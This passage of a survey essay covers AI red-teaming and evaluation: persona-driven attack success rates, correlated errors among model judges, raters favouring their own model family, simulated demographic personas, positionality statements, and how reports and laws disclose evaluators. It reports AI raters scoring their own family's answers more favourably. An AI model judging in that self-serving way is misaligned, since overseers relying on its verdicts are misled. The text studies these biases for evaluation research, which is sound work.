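| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success, GPT-4o | Variety, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Variety, six models |
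|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

The expert personas made attacks succeed more often. The two fixed ordinary-user personas helped slightly against GPT-4o, but across six models they did a little worse than no persona. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes an attack succeed, while details of everyday life add variety. The experiment cannot confirm this because the two kinds of persona differ in several ways. The revisionist persona's success may also have little to do with identity, because that persona moves requests into the past, a technique RainbowPlus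 already used.

Neither score measures coverage, since two requests with no words in common can expose the same fault. In the first study, GPT-4o also rewrote the requests, answered them and rated the answers, so an insult that GPT-4o does not recognize would go uncounted. The second study still used GPT-4o as both attacker and rater.

Deng and colleagues also asked 11 people who test AI systems at companies to write their own personas. Ten described themselves at least once, usually through their hobbies and background. When they invented someone else, they wrote more about skills and were more willing to pursue harmful content. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Writing as someone else might have spared the Korean graduates some distress, but it could also lead testers away from the experiences that made their knowledge useful.

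All 11 participants were surprised by requests the program produced from their own personas, and several used its suggestions to brainstorm. One said that most of the requests sounded like outsiders describing a group. The participants broadly agreed that the program should not replace human testers. Those who edited its output more had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). With only 11 people, these correlations only tentatively suggest that human revision accounted for much of the attacks' success.

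### Models that make the same mistakes

Using several models improves coverage only if they miss different things, which the covariance formula for evaluators measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. This suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem.

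To calculate how many independent votes a panel of models is worth, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. This measure differs from the effective number of evaluators, which shows how evenly people share the work. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

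All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Choosing one model from each family did not help, and the two most similar models came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

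Other tasks show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models choosing the better of two answers were worth 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family or the style of instructions did not remove the shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

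Shared errors are a bigger problem for raters than for attackers, because a majority vote is right only if most raters are, while a group of attackers needs only one success. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. If attacks resemble legal questions in this respect, which nobody has shown, a commissioner would gain more from mixing attacker models than from mixing rater models.

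### Raters that favour their relatives

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour answers from their own family by comparing how different raters treated the same family's answers. A model's preference for its own family's answers is not enough to show bias, because those answers may be better. Counting a tie as half a win, answers from the Qwen family won 62.0% of comparisons when a Qwen model was the rater and 54.4% when other models were. For the weaker Yi family, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore favoured their own answers by 7.6 percentage points, although looking only at how often each preferred its own answers would have made Qwen seem heavily biased and Yi almost neutral.

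All four families in the study showed some favouritism, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may partly explain this, as models found text from their own family easier to predict. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though that cannot prove the cause. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed which one the raters chose in 55.4% of cases.

Hiding the models' names does little to stop AI raters from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, raters did so even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the favouritism by about 8%.

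Two safety benchmarks found less cause for concern. *CAREBench* (2026), on risks to children, found no strong tendency for raters to pass answers from their own model family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had an OpenAI model and a Google model rate counselling replies for harm. The two raters agreed on about 60% of replies from an older OpenAI model and 62% of those from a Google model. This is a weak test of favouritism, since the raters could agree equally often about both models even if one rater were biased. The low agreement is also a reason for caution.

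A model's fixed idea of harm may matter more than its loyalties. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 rater models and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their own. If the pharmacy company tells such a rater that hospital staff may ask about lethal doses, the rater may still mark the answers unsafe. Models also recognize explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Medicines are regulated too, so the company should check its rater's verdicts against a pharmacist's.

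### Can a simulated identity stand in for a person?

A commissioner who cannot recruit enough people from a group might ask a model to rate as a member of that group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 models, using 43,402 ratings in which 971 people judged how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. Without a persona, the models gave ratings closest to those of white and college-educated people.

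Adding a persona often made the models worse at matching human ratings. When the researchers told assistant models to rate offensiveness as a Black person, the ratings moved further from those of Black raters. The change was equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction on a five-point scale.

The models seemed to exaggerate differences between groups or invent them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored texts 0.05 more offensive than the average rater, but a Black persona raised the models' scores by 0.08. Women's ratings barely differed from the average, yet a female persona raised the scores by 0.04. Personas helped for every group when the researchers used versions of the same models from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that training is a likely source of the problem. The texts were all in English, and each had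 only about six ratings, so there is little evidence of how a group viewed any one text.

More demographic detail does not reliably help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the available characteristics with five models. Agreement with human raters usually peaked with one to three characteristics and fell with the full profile. Part of that pattern is expected by chance, because eight characteristics form 56 different sets of three but only one full set, so the best set of three is more likely to score well by luck. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile.

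Other researchers are more optimistic. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) concludes that personas help models approximate human ratings, generally as well for minorities as for majorities, but less well when people disagree about a conversation. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a model can predict a group's average opinion better than a member of the group can.

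A model's guess can be closer to a group's overall view than the answer of one member. In the example of the reply about laxatives, 80% of the people who had had an eating disorder called it unsafe. Asking one of them gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%, with a typical error of 40 points. A model that guessed 70% would be only 10 points out. Asking 30 people reduces the typical error to about 7 points, which is smaller than the model's. Without asking a reasonable number of people, the company would not know whether the model was out by 10 points or by 50.

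An average also leaves out much of what a group's members contribute. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, and found that the models misrepresented groups and flattened the differences within them. A persona for a *jibangdae* graduate can draw only on what other people, often outsiders, have written about such graduates, while the Korean participants used incidents from their own lives. A persona also does not meet the achievement thesis of standpoint theory, because it has not worked out an understanding with other people who face the same treatment. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas are far from capturing lived experience and can be stereotypical.

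A persona may still suggest an attack that nobody had considered, and people can then check whether the failure is real. But there is no such check when the persona's rating is used as the evidence that a group would find an answer acceptable.

### From bias to position

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) question the assumption, implied by calling a rater model biased, that an unbiased one is possible. They argue that bias is a departure from some standard. The law can supply one for decisions such as hiring, but there is often no agreed standard when a model writes a story or discusses politics. They propose asking instead what position the model's words come from. They call this positionality, a term rooted in standpoint theory.

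The essay argues that particular people selected the texts, rated the answers and wrote the instructions behind a model's output. It therefore disagrees with developers, who tend to present their models as neutral, and with another writer, who has suggested that models offer a view from everywhere because they contain traces of so many people.

A model's position therefore builds up in layers: the world's texts, the selection used for training, the later training by human raters, the deployer's instructions, the application and the conversation. For each layer, the essay distinguishes who made it, what they intended and what the system does. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, meant to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed text in African-American English.

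This helps explain why personas disappoint. A persona is a thin layer on top of the others, and the model's earlier position can persist beneath it. According to the essay, statements about the people behind a model tend to concern those with less power, such as data labellers, while the companies offer only general claims about their values. A commissioner could use the layers as a checklist when deciding what to report about a model evaluator.

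One objection is that a model cannot have a position because it has no life and cannot answer for what it says. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that models are not accountable speakers, but point out that people treat them as if they were, and often believe them more than they should. Another objection is that the essay takes an idea developed by and for marginalized people and applies it to corporate products. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that they use the idea to challenge the excessive credibility people give those products.

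The essay presents no experiments, and its case against the word "bias" is weaker for raters than for chatbots in general, because a rater decides whether an answer is safe and whoever commissions it can often supply a standard. Occhipinti and colleagues could measure how far models departed from Black raters' judgements because they had those judgements for comparison. If the pharmacy company's rater misses wrong doses, the company should report how often. For a question such as whether to tell a worried carer how many sleeping tablets are dangerous, saying whose idea of harm the rater follows would be more informative than calling it unbiased.

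## Strong objectivity and whether declaring a bias helps

If every evaluator has a position, a company could disclose those positions to its readers, but experiments suggest that people often make poor use of disclosures. Researchers who want evaluators to examine themselves sometimes appeal to Sandra Harding's standard of strong objectivity, which calls for an investigation, a much bigger task than writing a short declaration.

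### Agreement among people who share an assumption

Scientists check one another's work partly by repeating it. If two researchers study the same thing and get different answers, one of them may have made a mistake or let a personal preference interfere. Harding argues that this check removes only the values and interests that differ among the researchers, so any assumption they all share remains. She calls this standard "weak objectivity."

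Suppose a patient tells a pharmacy chatbot that she is rationing her insulin until payday, and the chatbot tells her to ask her doctor before changing the dose. Five raters with good health insurance assume that anybody can call a doctor, so they rate this reply and 39 others like it as safe. Somebody who has rationed insulin would call the replies unsafe, because they don't tell a patient who cannot afford a doctor the warning signs of a medical emergency.

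If each rater also clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, a majority vote of the five is wrong less than 1% of the time on ordinary replies. It is wrong more than 99% of the time on the 40 replies that depend on the shared assumption, because a rater gives the right verdict on those only by misclicking. The raters agree equally often in both cases, so a high agreement score would not reveal the problem.

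Harding also complains that the usual rules of method start too late. They mostly govern what philosophers call the context of justification, in which researchers test a hypothesis, rather than the context of discovery, in which they choose a problem and define their terms. In red-teaming, the commissioner picks the harms and defines what counts as a failure before anyone attacks the system, so even scrupulous scoring leaves those choices unexamined.

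Strong objectivity requires researchers to study themselves and their community as critically as they study anything else. Harding argues that widely shared beliefs act as evidence at every stage of research, including decisions about when to stop and how to report results. She proposes starting research from marginalized people's lives to make those beliefs visible.

In Harding's account, research questions come from these people's lives, but the people themselves do not necessarily have the answers, which often lie in what more powerful people do. An investigation of the insulin replies might start with patients who ration their medicine, then turn to the company to find out who decided that sending a patient to a doctor makes a reply safe, and what kind of patient they had in mind.

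In *After Mr. Nowhere*, Harding (2015) uses archaeology to show how far researchers can share control with the people their work affects. Drawing on Alison Wylie, she describes archaeologists who only consult Indigenous communities and get their consent, others who give something back, such as training, and a few who let the communities help set the research agenda. By that standard, asking patients to comment on a finished list of harms gives them very little control.

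Harding goes further and says that a fully critical study of a community is possible only from the perspective of people it has marginalized. The insulin example does not support so strong a claim, because it requires only somebody who doesn't share the raters' assumption. A doctor from a free clinic might do as well as a patient. Harding's preference for marginalized people in particular depends on the thesis that they are better placed to know some things.

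### The bias paradox

That thesis is hard to reconcile with Harding's claim that everybody's view is partial. If nobody has an impartial view, it is unclear why the patients' view would be better than the raters'. If there is an impartial standard for comparing them, perhaps researchers should use that standard instead. *The bias paradox* traces the name of this problem to the philosopher Louise Antony, who wrote about it in 1993.

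Antony replies that bias is not always bad. People who came to the evidence with no expectations could not learn from it, because any set of observations fits countless theories. Whether a bias is good or bad depends on whether it leads towards the truth or away from it, which only investigation can show. A tester's suspicion that chatbots neglect poor patients is a good bias if it helps her find real failures.

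This works well when testers can check whether a failure is real against something independent of their bias. A pharmacist, for example, can check a dose against a reference book. But if a suspicious tester also decides what counts as neglect, her success rate cannot show that her suspicion helps her find real failures.

The philosopher Kristina Rolin gave a different answer in 2006, arguing that nobody has to justify a belief from a neutral position. In any inquiry, people start from assumptions they may rely on until somebody gives a reason to doubt them. They can use those assumptions to judge whether one view is more biased than another. The raters and the patients both accept that going without insulin can kill, and that may be enough common ground for the patients to convince the raters that the reply is dangerous. Rolin's approach also lets researchers treat the advantage of marginalized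 people as a hypothesis to test, instead of having to assume it.

Engqvist (2020), in *Bias Paradox*, denies that standpoint theories contradict themselves. One reason to agree is that people can compare two views without having a perfect one. For example, travellers with two incomplete maps can still discover that one leaves out more roads.

Harding answers that objectivity never depended on neutrality. It requires researchers to be fair to the evidence and to their severest critics, and each discipline has standards for judging whether they have been. She argues that values do not automatically spoil research, since guns designed by militarists still hit their targets. She also claims that values that advance democracy have produced less distorted beliefs, which is harder to test because people with different politics will disagree about which values advance democracy.

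Rolin's later handbook chapter, *Philosophy of Science*, describes the paradox as the problem of criticizing some biases while accepting that others help. Commissioners face the same problem when they want suspicious attackers but even-handed raters. The replies to the paradox give them a reason to check what each bias does, but not to think that naming a bias removes it.

### What evaluators cannot declare about themselves

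In a positionality statement, researchers or evaluators declare the backgrounds and commitments that may have shaped their work. The five raters could declare their ages, ethnicities, professions and health insurance, but they would not mention their assumption about doctors, because they don't know they are making it. Someone else could find it by asking them to explain their verdicts, or by comparing those verdicts with patients' judgements.

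Feminist geographers often advised researchers to aim for a full understanding of themselves, the people they studied and the setting. The geographer Gillian Rose begins *Situating knowledges* with her own failure to reach that understanding.

Many declarations also don't explain how the person making them affected the work. *Qualitative research reporting in genetic counseling* found that published statements in that field tended to describe the researchers' roles, such as interviewer or coder, without necessarily saying how these affected the design or analysis.

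*Qualitative Evidence Synthesis (QES) for Guidelines* reprints, as an example, a statement by researchers who reviewed evidence for a guideline on antenatal care. They declared that they had all begun with the belief that formal care paid too much attention to clinical procedures and too little to women's psychological and social needs. They therefore used a form of analysis that looks for evidence against what the analyst expects. The statement is useful because readers can see which way the team leaned and what it did about it, though they still have to judge whether the remedy worked.

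### The dispute over positionality statements

*Positionality and Its Problems* (Savolainen, Casey and colleagues, 2023, *Perspectives on Psychological Science*) gives three reasons for avoiding positionality statements altogether.

One objection to positionality statements is that nobody can write a credible one, because the author's position also limits what the author can say about it. Karhulahti (2024), in *Positionality statements in science*, replies that statements will contain errors, as a study's other assumptions do, and that readers also cannot be certain that researchers have honestly reported every data exclusion. Karhulahti regards a statement made before a study as a hypothesis about how the researcher's outlook could affect the findings.

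The objection is weak when an evaluator declares shares in a company, which other people may be able to check. It is strongest when the evaluator declares a belief that all their colleagues also hold, the kind of bias that most concerned Harding.

Savolainen and colleagues also consider the statements unnecessary. They argue that science reduces bias through collective criticism, which does not depend on the biographies of individual scholars. They would rather protect scholars' freedom and insist on open, rigorous methods.

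Karhulahti answers that some methods cannot be fully open. An ethnographer can write down only a small part of what happens, so it matters who chose what to record. Similarly, a non-Korean researcher studying medical interviews from South Korea may miss signals that would be obvious to Korean colleagues, but may notice other things more clearly because she is an outsider.

Red-teaming has the same limitation, since a log records the prompts an attacker sent but not the ones she never thought of. Savolainen and colleagues also rely on collective criticism, which many red-team findings don't receive because outsiders cannot repeat a confidential test. Their argument therefore applies better to published science than to company reports.

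The remaining reason is that asking scholars for personal information undermines the norms that keep research impartial. Some journals, for example, hide authors' names so that reviewers will judge only the work. Disclosure can also harm the people who disclose. *Increasing disability inclusion through self-relevant research* warns that people with an invisible disability may feel pressure to reveal it when they do not feel safe doing so. A rater who has had an eating disorder could face the same pressure if a company published a statement for each of its raters.

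Some of the sharpest criticism of positionality statements comes from scholars who want research to pay more attention to power. In *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality*, international relations scholars Gani and Khan (2024) argue that confessing privilege can relieve researchers' guilt and restore their authority, especially over women of colour, without making research more equal. A company could likewise get credit for disclosing that most of its testers are American engineers without changing whom it hires.

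The psychologist Sebastian Cordoba defends positionality statements for both quantitative and qualitative work in *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, arguing that people shape all research. Cordoba reports that some journals and publishers now require them. Karhulahti thinks journals should not require them, and that a statement should fit the study and cover only what is likely to affect the data. For example, a researcher's clinical training probably matters in a psychiatric interview, but not every identity on a standard list does.

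### How readers react to a personal stake

Savolainen and colleagues' worry about impartiality is partly a prediction about readers, which experiments can test. In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) showed people in Germany a research proposal on how colleagues react to queer employees, written by a fictional Dr. Lohr. Dr. Lohr identified as homosexual and personally affected by the research in one version, and said the opposite in the other. The analysis covered 314 people, mostly students.

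On a six-point scale, readers rated Dr. Lohr's trustworthiness at an average of 4.92 in the first version and 4.66 in the second. They expected the future findings to be about equally credible in both. But the effect on trust depended on readers' existing attitudes towards LGBTQ issues. Those with more favourable attitudes trusted Dr. Lohr more as an affected researcher, while the declaration made no clear difference to those with less favourable attitudes.

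The less favourable readers in this comparison were still fairly sympathetic. The researchers estimated the effect at one standard deviation below the average attitude, or about 3.9, which is above the middle of the scale. We can therefore learn little from this sample about how hostile readers would react. From this experiment and a second one, which used veganism as the polarizing topic, the researchers conclude that people with unfavourable attitudes trusted affected researchers less. In the second experiment, readers' reactions also influenced their opinion of the whole field.

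This supports the worry that a declaration encourages readers to judge the author by the readers' own sympathies. If a red team reports that its raters belong to the group an insult targets, the same disclosure may lead some readers to trust the ratings more and others to trust them less.

The experiment does not show whether declaring a position is better than staying silent, because Dr. Lohr made a declaration in both versions. It also measured trust in research that had not yet taken place, so readers had no result to correct. The researchers also excluded 67 of the original 411 participants for failing a question about what Dr. Lohr had disclosed, and a declaration can hardly help readers who do not notice or remember it.

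Readers also do not always react to an author's personal experience. *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* (2026) reports three German experiments in which an author's academic expertise affected how credible a scientific text seemed, but personal expertise and gender did not.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Declaring a bias can also change the behaviour of the person who declares it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close suggested a figure.

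Advisers who earned more when the guessers were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers examined two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their figures to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The researchers also found that showing listeners biased and unbiased advice side by side remedied their failure to discount enough. This supports having two teams with different stakes rate the same replies.

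These results are limited evidence about red-teaming, because the advisers were strangers with little reputation to lose and could not turn down the incentive. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers avoid a conflict of interest, and found that the prospect of disclosure made them more likely to do so. A testing firm could respond to disclosure by refusing to sell the pharmacy company other services. Disclosure is less likely to work this way on evaluators' convictions, which they cannot simply choose not to have.

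Expert readers may not correct for a disclosed conflict of interest at all. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues randomly varied whether a medical journal's reviewers saw the authors' declarations. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the declarations made no detectable difference to reviewers' quality scores. Some reviewers may have thought the conflicts harmless, and others may not have known how much to adjust their scores.

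### Annotators who examine their own position

Declarations might be more useful if evaluators made them about particular judgements instead of about themselves in general. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Label from Somewhere* with 30 crowdworkers who judged whether short texts were fair. The task resembles a red-team rater's, although the study did not involve attacks on an AI system.

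The workers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Next, they reread each advertisement, highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, labelled each passage with the parts of their identity that had influenced them, and explained why. The researchers later interviewed five of the workers.

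The relevant part of a person's identity changed with the text. One Black woman cited her gender when she objected to the job advertisement's description of a male-dominated executive team. For the beauty advertisement, she cited her ethnicity because she thought the text treated darker skin as inferior. A fixed demographic profile would have recorded her gender and ethnicity but not when each mattered.

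Some workers also described the limits of what they knew. A white man wrote that he sometimes struggled to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. Knowing this could help a commissioner decide which of the man's judgements to check with someone else.

The labels were not always reliable, however, so a reader who saw only the labels would sometimes correct for the wrong thing. One woman explained that people on low incomes might feel excluded by a luxury product, but labelled the passage with her gender. Other workers wrote almost nothing.

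Arzberger and colleagues report that reflection led some workers to revise their judgements, but do not say how many. In the case they describe, a woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude perfectly fluent bilingual people. The task also made her reread the text, which might have been enough to change her mind. The study had no comparison group that reread the texts without reflecting on identity, so the effect of reflection cannot be separated from the effect of rereading.

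The design may also have encouraged the workers to talk about identity. The researchers asked about ethnicity and gender at the start and deliberately chose texts with obvious signs of gender discrimination. Workers might have given other reasons without these cues.

In Munir and colleagues' experiment, a short conversation about raters' own lives raised their average harm ratings. This is stronger evidence that reflection can change judgements, but it does not show that the new judgements were more accurate, because neither study had correct answers to check judgements against.

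Arzberger and colleagues cite Harding and argue that making subjectivity visible strengthens objectivity. Their method partly meets her standard because it opens the raters' reasons to scrutiny. But the raters did not choose the texts or the definition of fairness. Strong objectivity would require examining the people who did equally closely, as well as the beliefs they shared with the raters. In a published statement about themselves, the researchers do mention their feminist commitments and say that none of them relies on crowdwork for income.

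Reflection is also slow and sometimes painful. The workers took an average of 32 minutes, including the introduction, to judge two texts. At that pace, one rater would need about 93 hours for the 350 conversations in the DICES study, though raters would probably get faster with practice. One interviewee found it emotional to recall his childhood, and another felt guilty about her advantages. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complex judgements.

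### When a reader can correct for a bias

To correct a verdict for a rater's bias, a reader needs to know which way the bias pushes it and roughly how far. Disclosing that the rater hopes for a second contract at least suggests that she may call too many replies safe, but disclosing that she is a 40-year-old engineer indicates neither the direction nor the size of any bias.

The size of the correction has to come from evidence about how the rater judges. Suppose that 20% of the pharmacy chatbot's replies are dangerous. The company tests two raters on replies that independent specialists have already classified. A rater with no stake in the result calls 90% of harmless replies and 10% of dangerous ones safe. The rater who wants another contract calls 95% of harmless replies and 40% of dangerous ones safe. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a new reply is dangerous after each verdict:

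| Verdict | Rater with no stake | Rater who wants another contract |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3% | 10% |
| Unsafe | 69% | 75% |

A reader should therefore put less trust in the second rater's "safe" verdicts but slightly more in her "unsafe" ones, because she gives those against her own interest. Without the test, a reader would know which way to correct for her bias but not by how much.

Even the direction of a bias can be uncertain when it comes from a person's convictions or background. In Borjas and Breznau's experiment, for example, the teams' politics did not reliably predict any one team's answer. The company would have to test its own raters rather than assume that people who share an outlook make the same errors.

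If evaluators declare their expectations before they see any results, as Karhulahti recommends, they cannot tailor the declaration to fit what they found. Disclosure can also change how people behave, so the company should test its raters after telling them what it will disclose. Error rates measured before then may no longer apply.

These corrections work only for recorded verdicts. If nobody on the team thought to ask about rationing insulin, a reader cannot estimate how many dangerous replies the testers missed. Declaring that every tester had good health insurance might still help the next commissioner decide whom to recruit.

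## What reports disclose and what rules require

Readers can account for an evaluator's background or financial stake only if someone discloses it. Published evaluations usually give more detail about the test than about the people who ran it. Several American states passed laws on AI evaluators in 2026, but these mainly cover competence and financial independence.

### Twenty reports on leading models

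*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Developers wrote 13 of them, and the other seven came from Apollo Research, METR and government AI safety institutes. The reports cover several kinds of evaluation, including red-teaming and standard benchmark tests.

The researchers scored how fully each report described nine elements, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account, but did not judge how good the evaluation was. For example, a report that said nobody had reviewed the work and explained why would get full marks on that element.

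| Element | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choices made | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, pay and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Twelve reports gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of past evaluations or their position. Only three gave any detail on the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline, a score to compare with the model's. Readers therefore learned almost nothing about what stake the people who designed and ran the tests had in the results.

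If the pharmacy company wrote only that "medical experts" had tested its chatbot, it would probably score 1 for describing its evaluators. Readers would not know whether the experts included a crisis counsellor or that the testing firm hoped for a second contract.

The seven reports by outside organisations were no more open, and none gave any information on selection, pay or conflicts of interest. Their average score for describing the evaluators was 0.57, compared with 0.85 for the developers' reports, but seven reports are too few to draw firm conclusions from that gap. The survey covered only the reports, so it would have missed a conflict-of-interest policy on an organisation's website.

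Reporting also varied within companies. For describing the evaluators, Google DeepMind got full marks in one of its four documents, a score of 1 in another and 0 in the other two, so confidentiality probably doesn't fully explain the gaps.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who design evaluations, write reports or work on evaluation policy. One said that writers leave out details about evaluators because they lack time or think a technical account is enough to show the quality of the work. Several said that people in the field judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and previous work. A pharmacy chain deciding whether to use a chatbot may not know the evaluators' reputations, so it needs a written account more than people in the field do.

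Reports with the same score on a three-point scale can differ greatly, and the researchers did not choose the reports at random. Developers may also have changed their practices since early 2025. The 2026 accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI list categories such as crowdworkers and external testers, but an "external tester" could be a nurse or a security engineer, and the label doesn't specify which languages they speak.

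### What researchers say about their annotators

Academic papers offer a larger sample. Researchers often ask annotators to judge AI-written text, a task much like a red-team rater's. Two 2026 audits checked what papers from the main language-technology conferences disclose about these annotators.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer AI-written text. Twenty-six were about safety or getting models to break their rules. The researchers checked each paper for 20 items and gave credit for any mention, however brief. They thought most studies should report 15 or 16, but at least half the papers reported seven or fewer.

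Only 29% of the papers mentioned pay, and 35% named the platform researchers used to recruit annotators. About 46% reported agreement among annotators. This figure is not always needed, for example if the annotators settled their differences by discussion, but without it a reader usually cannot tell whether a verdict was unanimous or close.

Of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed, 29% gave no demographic information about their annotators. The other 71% may have given little, because details such as education counted as demographic information. Among papers that described their annotators, 48% mentioned education and 27% language, but only 12% mentioned gender and 9% country of residence. The most common number of annotators was three. If a paper reports the majority view of three people and does not say where they live, a reader can't tell whether annotators in another country would reach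 the same verdict.

Even well-intentioned disclosures can be inaccurate. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own study as a model for others. In it, they report that their coders agreed on 73% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but in their methods section they give 81% and 0.51.

The other audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. (NLP, or natural language processing, studies how computers handle human language.) An AI model extracted the information, and on a test set it matched the agreed human labels about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two human coders matched each other.

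For 90.4% of the tasks, researchers described how they recruited annotators, and for 86.5% they described the annotators' expertise. They reported language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. The recruitment figure is consistent with the 35% in the other audit, which looked for the particular platform, because researchers can report using crowdworkers without saying where they found them.

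The figure for language is especially worrying for red-teaming. Singapore's challenge exposed failures that depended on local idioms and stereotypes, which an annotator with weak language skills could easily miss. If annotators' language skills are not reported, readers cannot check them, although Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that missing information does not prove the annotators lacked those skills.

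Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech mentioned demographics somewhat more often than other papers, but their reporting was not better overall. Researchers also disclosed less about annotators who evaluated a model than about those who helped create a dataset, and red-teaming is closer to model evaluation. Disclosure rates for the whole field may be lower than the audit found, because it selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation.

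In 2022, conferences in this field introduced a checklist for authors covering data, annotators and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared reporting before and after. Reporting had been improving since 2018, rose modestly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before 2022. They found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, and eight yearly averages are too few to isolate its effect. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a checklist alone will fix poor reporting. Mei and colleagues note that authors complete such checklists themselves and that reviewers rarely check the answers.

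### International and voluntary frameworks

A developer may say little about its evaluators because nobody has asked it to. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 regulations, guidelines and company policies to see whether they required or recommended reporting each element of an evaluation. Eleven covered who the evaluators were, eight covered matters such as their selection and conflicts of interest, and only two covered their access and resources. Of the six entries for national or regional regulation, only the European Union's covered who the evaluators were.

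These counts overstate what the rules require because they treat voluntary recommendations the same as legal duties. NIST's risk management framework covered every element except access, but companies don't have to follow it.

NIST's voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI is unusual in addressing diversity. It advises that red teams with varied demographic and professional backgrounds can help find flaws in the different settings where people will use a system. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework.

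The European entry covered all nine elements, but Staufer and colleagues based that score on the EU's AI Act and the third draft of a code of practice for general-purpose models. The final code, published in July 2025, asks signatories to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators for the most serious risks, with some exceptions. The Act is binding, but signing the code is voluntary.

### State laws in the United States

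Illinois, California and Connecticut all passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026. They generally call the evaluators auditors or independent verification organisations.

| Law | Competence | Independence | Information about evaluators | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Requires screening for conflicts | Developer publishes the audit report | Large developers of leading models, from 2028 |
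| California SB 813 | Condition of state recognition | Condition of state recognition | Annual report to a state agency and the legislature | Only evaluators that seek recognition |
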